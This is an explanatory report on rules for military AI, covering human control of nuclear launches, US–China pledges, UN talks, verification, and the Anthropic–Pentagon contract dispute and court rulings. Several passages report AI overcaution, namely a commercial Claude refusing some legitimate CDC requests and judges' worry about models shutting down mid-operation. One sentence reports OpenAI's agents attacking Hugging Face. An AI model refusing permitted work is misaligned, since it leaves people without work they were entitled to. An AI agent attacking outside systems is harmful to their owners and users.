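US law on AI and nuclear weapons consists mainly of a statement of policy. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 provides that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section also protects the checks that confirm an order is genuine. A president could not lawfully ignore an outright ban, but has more discretion under a statement of policy. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

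Executive policy was stricter in one respect. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Guidance issued in October 2024 under National Security Memorandum-25 prohibited government agencies from removing that human. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may restore the ban. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects to NSPM-11 mainly on civil-liberties grounds, but for nuclear weapons, losing the requirement that covered "informing" the president's decisions may matter more.

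Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in a statement on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches. In May 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean invited China and Russia to do the same, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore made such a pledge, though none of the pledges is a treaty.

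The states that made these pledges probably gave up little, since no nuclear-armed state is known to want a machine that launches by itself in peacetime. Even Soviet leaders kept duty officers in Perimeter, their system for retaliating after a strike on Moscow. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* predicts that agreement on other autonomous weapons will be much harder, because automation there can give an advantage in battle. The pledges still have some use, because a leader who broke one would have to explain why or do so in secret, and a secret machine cannot make threats more believable.

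### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, China's statement said that "AI must be kept under human control". The American statement announced a dialogue on very advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither measure includes enforcement or verification.

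They met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement, so the only evidence for it is Bessent's spoken account.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one place and major ones in another, and notes that neither government has explained how it would work. If the agreement covers every decision to fire, using a warship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode would break it, unless switching the gun on counts as human involvement. If it covers only major decisions, automatic interception could continue, but each government could decide for itself which decisions are major.

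### Talks at the United Nations

Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on these weapons. A year later it passed another resolution by 164 to 6, with the United States switching from voting in favour to voting against. Neither resolution is binding, and the countries that build the most advanced weapons are among those that opposed or abstained.

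The main negotiations take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. A group of experts there had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draw up elements of a possible agreement. No treaty on autonomous weapons is yet in force. More than 40 countries have endorsed a voluntary US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI.

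Definitions have been a persistent obstacle. The American definition covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, and critics say it could include naval mines. In 2018 China proposed counting only weapons that nobody can stop once started and that expand their own abilities beyond what people expect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that thresholds like this exclude nearly every system now in use. A country could support a ban under such a definition without giving up any weapons it already has.

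They suggest basing oversight on what a system does, with extra oversight if it relies on machine learning that could fail in ways specific to AI and if it helps to decide on, or advise about, the use of lethal force. This test would cover a model that ranks targets for an officer in the loop, but not Patriot, which follows fixed rules and has still killed friendly aircrew. A law based on the test would therefore have to add to the existing rules for older automatic weapons, not replace them.

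### Human control when AI shapes the options

AI might identify an attack, estimate its size and rule out 37 of 40 possible responses before a president saw any of them. If he then personally ordered a launch, he would still have kept control of the decision under the Biden–Xi wording. Section 1638 would also be satisfied, because people would carry out his order.

Keeping humans in control of weapons is becoming a practical problem. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission. The paper warns that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the final decision. In China, specialists see AI as a core technology for decision support, according to Yuan (2026). *AI military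 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over targeting.

Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop", define the degree of control they require and set red lines for AI in nuclear systems. A ban on all AI in warning and planning would be a clear line, but it would also rule out software that could expose a false alarm. A narrower rule would bar leaders from ordering a launch on evidence that reached them only through AI. Officers would then need direct access to the sensors, as they had in 1979 and 1980. Staff could also prepare at least one option without AI for the leader to compare with the AI-generated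 options, which might reduce automation bias.

NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That standard suits an interceptor, which a supervising officer could abort in flight. It is not sufficient for nuclear missiles, because no one can recall them after launch, so control has to come before then.

### Whether the rules cover missile defence

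| Rule | Status | Intercepting a missile | Attacking people | Using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy | Yes, with an exemption for local defence | Yes | No specific rule |
| Section 1638 (2024) | Policy statement in law | No | No | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Political pledge | No | No | Yes |
| Senate committee's draft (2026) | Not yet law | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a ban |
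| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | Spoken account only | Unclear | Apparently | Apparently |

The directive exempts autonomous weapons like the Phalanx and Patriot from the senior reviews if an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against an attack too fast or too large to handle otherwise. They must target objects, not people. This exemption is sensible and closely matches the evidence on where automatic fire is most useful.

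Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would fit the exemption badly, because they would defend a whole country and might fire over another one at a rocket whose destination was still uncertain. On a plain reading, they would need the full reviews before development and before use, or a waiver. The Pentagon could widen the exemption in its revision of the rules, which would be a significant change even if the words "human judgment" stayed the same.

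If the revision also treated targeting software as a weapon, as CSIS proposes, it would bring Golden Dome's command system, where most of the important choices are made, under review. But CSIS would include any agent whose actions can lead to destruction, so reviewers might have to examine every program that passes data to a weapon. A small staff could then approve most of them without examining them properly.

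### How a rival could check

A promise of human control is hard to verify because the same weapon can run with or without a human in the loop, and switching between the two might mean changing a single setting. No armed force would let a rival read its software, and even if one did, the rival could not be sure that the code it read was the code in use.

Outside observers could use launch timing to detect automatic fire, but not to show that a country is unable to fire automatically. If an interceptor regularly left its launcher half a second after its radar found the target, nobody could have considered the shot. A delay of 30 seconds would prove much less, because the owner might have slowed the system down for the test.

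Inspectors might have more success checking a physical safeguard, such as a launch circuit that stays open until two people turn keys. They would look for a hidden bypass. If each visit had a 5% chance of finding it, New START's maximum of 18 visits a year would give inspectors about a 60% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸). More visits would not help if the bypass were in software that inspectors could not examine. New START has expired, and China was never a party to it.

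Lonergan thinks it is more realistic to judge the US–China measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make each side more transparent to the other. An incident channel could help after two satellites' defences had reacted to each other, when there may be days to talk, but not during a boost-phase interception. The channel also works only if the government at fault knows what has happened, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

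American and Chinese experts have been working on shared terms since 2019, in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American definitions, and the Chinese experts wrote their own. *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in 2026, pairs American and Chinese views on which uses are acceptable. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the two sides had not finished a common glossary, and that the Chinese vocabulary included "meaningful human control" but the American one did not. Without agreed definitions, each government could believe that it was keeping its promise while the other believed that it was cheating, although agreed definitions would not stop either from cheating.

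Perry World House is more hopeful about nuclear agreements on AI than about traditional arms control. It argues that AI's rapid progress matters less than armed forces' slow adoption of it, and that negotiators could refer to testing standards that companies have already published. NSPM-11 gives reason to doubt that adoption will be slow, because it orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". An agreement about who must approve a launch would last longer than one about particular models, which could be out of date within months.

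The nuclear powers could also avoid the software problem by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, as War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* suggests. Satellites and inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew, though not always what it carries. However, Russia has already built an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo and would have to give it up.

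## A case report: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rules on military AI mostly bind governments. In late 2025 Anthropic, a supplier, tried to keep some limits of its own, and an early argument with the Pentagon was about missile defence.

That December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's rule against autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's AI could stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports two accounts of the answer. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack and check. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view say the company offered an exception for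 missile defence. Its spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said that "every iteration" of its proposed contract language would have let its models support missile defence.

Michael later told a court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Judge Rita Lin quotes his statement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute. The quoted passage does not mention missiles. Both sides could therefore be partly right, if Amodei spoke about exceptions in general and the written drafts then exempted missile defence. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the limits. But no transcript of the conversation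 appears to be public. Whether the remark covered missile defence matters because nobody could make such a call in the 90 seconds of Michael's best-known example.

### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 its terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

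On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

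The argument that models are not reliable enough should weaken as they improve. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that better test results would resolve the dispute.

Anthropic knows its models better than any outsider, and its claim fits the inconsistent advice that language models gave in simulated crises. However, no public test appears to have measured how often Claude would choose the wrong target. The claim is also slightly at odds with the exception for missile defence, since a model that confuses a civilian with a fighter might also confuse an airliner with a missile. The firing rule could justify the exception, because a mistaken interception usually does less harm than a mistaken attack on people, and a failure to intercept could let a missile destroy a city.

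### The case for "all lawful uses"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. A Pentagon official defended the policy to Albergotti by saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

Michael's question shows what the official meant. A ban on autonomous weapons needed an exception for missile defence, and somebody had to think of it beforehand. The next emergency might be a combined raid by drones and crewed aircraft, which an exception for missiles would not clearly cover. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also relies on exemptions written in advance, but it lets the deputy secretary waive the required reviews in an emergency, whereas only Anthropic could waive a limit in its contract.

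Officials also argued that elected governments should decide how armed forces fight. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. It objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This argument is serious because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a company can change its limits for commercial reasons.

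Amodei conceded in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A supplier that the Pentagon can replace can block the use of its own product, but not an operation. But at the time Claude was one of very few models available for classified work, and replacing it would take months.

The clause's weakness is the word "lawful". No US law forbids autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon writes most of the policy on them, so a supplier that accepted the clause would be agreeing to whatever later policy allowed. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal site Lawfare that Congress should set these rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive haggling over them. That would answer the objection about voters without leaving the Pentagon to limit itself.

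### From ultimatum to designation

Relations worsened after US forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, how the model had been used. A Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Amodei told officials that the company did not object to that use.

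On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. According to Albergotti, Amodei repeated at the meeting that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

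Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

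Michael set out the formal reasons for the designation in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, that it had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that it had become hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Perhaps Michael believed that a signed contract would remove the risk. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with the memo.

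### Other suppliers

Hegseth told Amodei that other companies had never raised such concerns. A Pentagon official told Albergotti in February that xAI had already agreed to classified use of its model and that others were close to agreeing.

OpenAI announced its own deal as Anthropic's collapsed. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". If OpenAI did negotiate a safety layer, it got more than the bare clause. But the memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted, because Amodei was a rival who had just lost his own contract. Some OpenAI and Google employees sided with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief they filed in a personal capacity.

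As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It was also starting to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude. If another company's model does what Claude's terms prohibited, and does so less reliably, Anthropic's refusal will have made that use more dangerous. But the refusal will have achieved more than the contract could if it leads Congress to write limits for everyone.

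### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on one designation on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled on the other on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
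| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

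By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI and relied instead on its distrust of the company. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's limits.

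The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted in its September opinion that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably treat that as a risk.

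The rulings are compatible on the meaning of a supply-chain risk, because the two laws define it differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because the judges looked at largely the same events and disagreed about why the government acted.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law covers only deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or be treated as a national security threat. If the majority's reading stands, a supplier that wants limits on military use risks that treatment as well as the loss of a contract.

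Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon or whether a person should have to approve each attack, because they were not asked to.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported for DefenseScoop in October 2026. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have answered by early December.

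### Refusing to act and acting wrongly

The D.C. Circuit majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. In the firing rule, this is M, the harm of holding fire when the attack is real. Anthropic worried about F, the harm of firing when the attack is not real. Both worries arise because nobody can fully predict what these models will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. She suggested that this could justify the Pentagon's caution about the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason for caution about letting the model fire.

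The contract was unlikely to make Claude stop working mid-operation. According to Lin's order, the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see the military's prompts or shut down a deployed model. A refusal would more likely come from training. In 2025 the US public health agency, the CDC, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military uses a separate model made for national security users, but training shapes its behaviour too. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not by itself have changed that training or made Claude better at choosing targets.

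The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why this was not enough. One possible reason is that tests can miss rare failures. If a new version refused one proper order in 1,000, a test with 500 orders would miss the problem about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The test would be just as likely to miss a version that attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 orders, and the same is true for models from every other supplier.

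### How much control a contract can give

The two sides were closer on missile defence than their public statements suggested. Both accepted that AI could help to intercept missiles, even automatically, though they disagreed about what Amodei had said in December. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with" actually using Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. If that is true, the limits would have had little effect on the Pentagon at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who could set them.

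Most of the evidence about the dispute comes from people with something to gain, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and benefits from a reputation for safety, while officials had to justify an unprecedented penalty against an American company. The emails in the court record are better evidence than the anonymous briefings, but they cover only the negotiation, not the classified work, so they cannot show whether the Pentagon had an autonomous weapon in mind for Claude or how Claude would have performed in one.

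The dispute is also a poor test of whether company limits keep people in control of weapons. Anthropic could not see how the military used its model, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the limits and would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. The Pentagon could have accepted both limits and then broken one in a classified programme, and Anthropic would have had no evidence to take to court.
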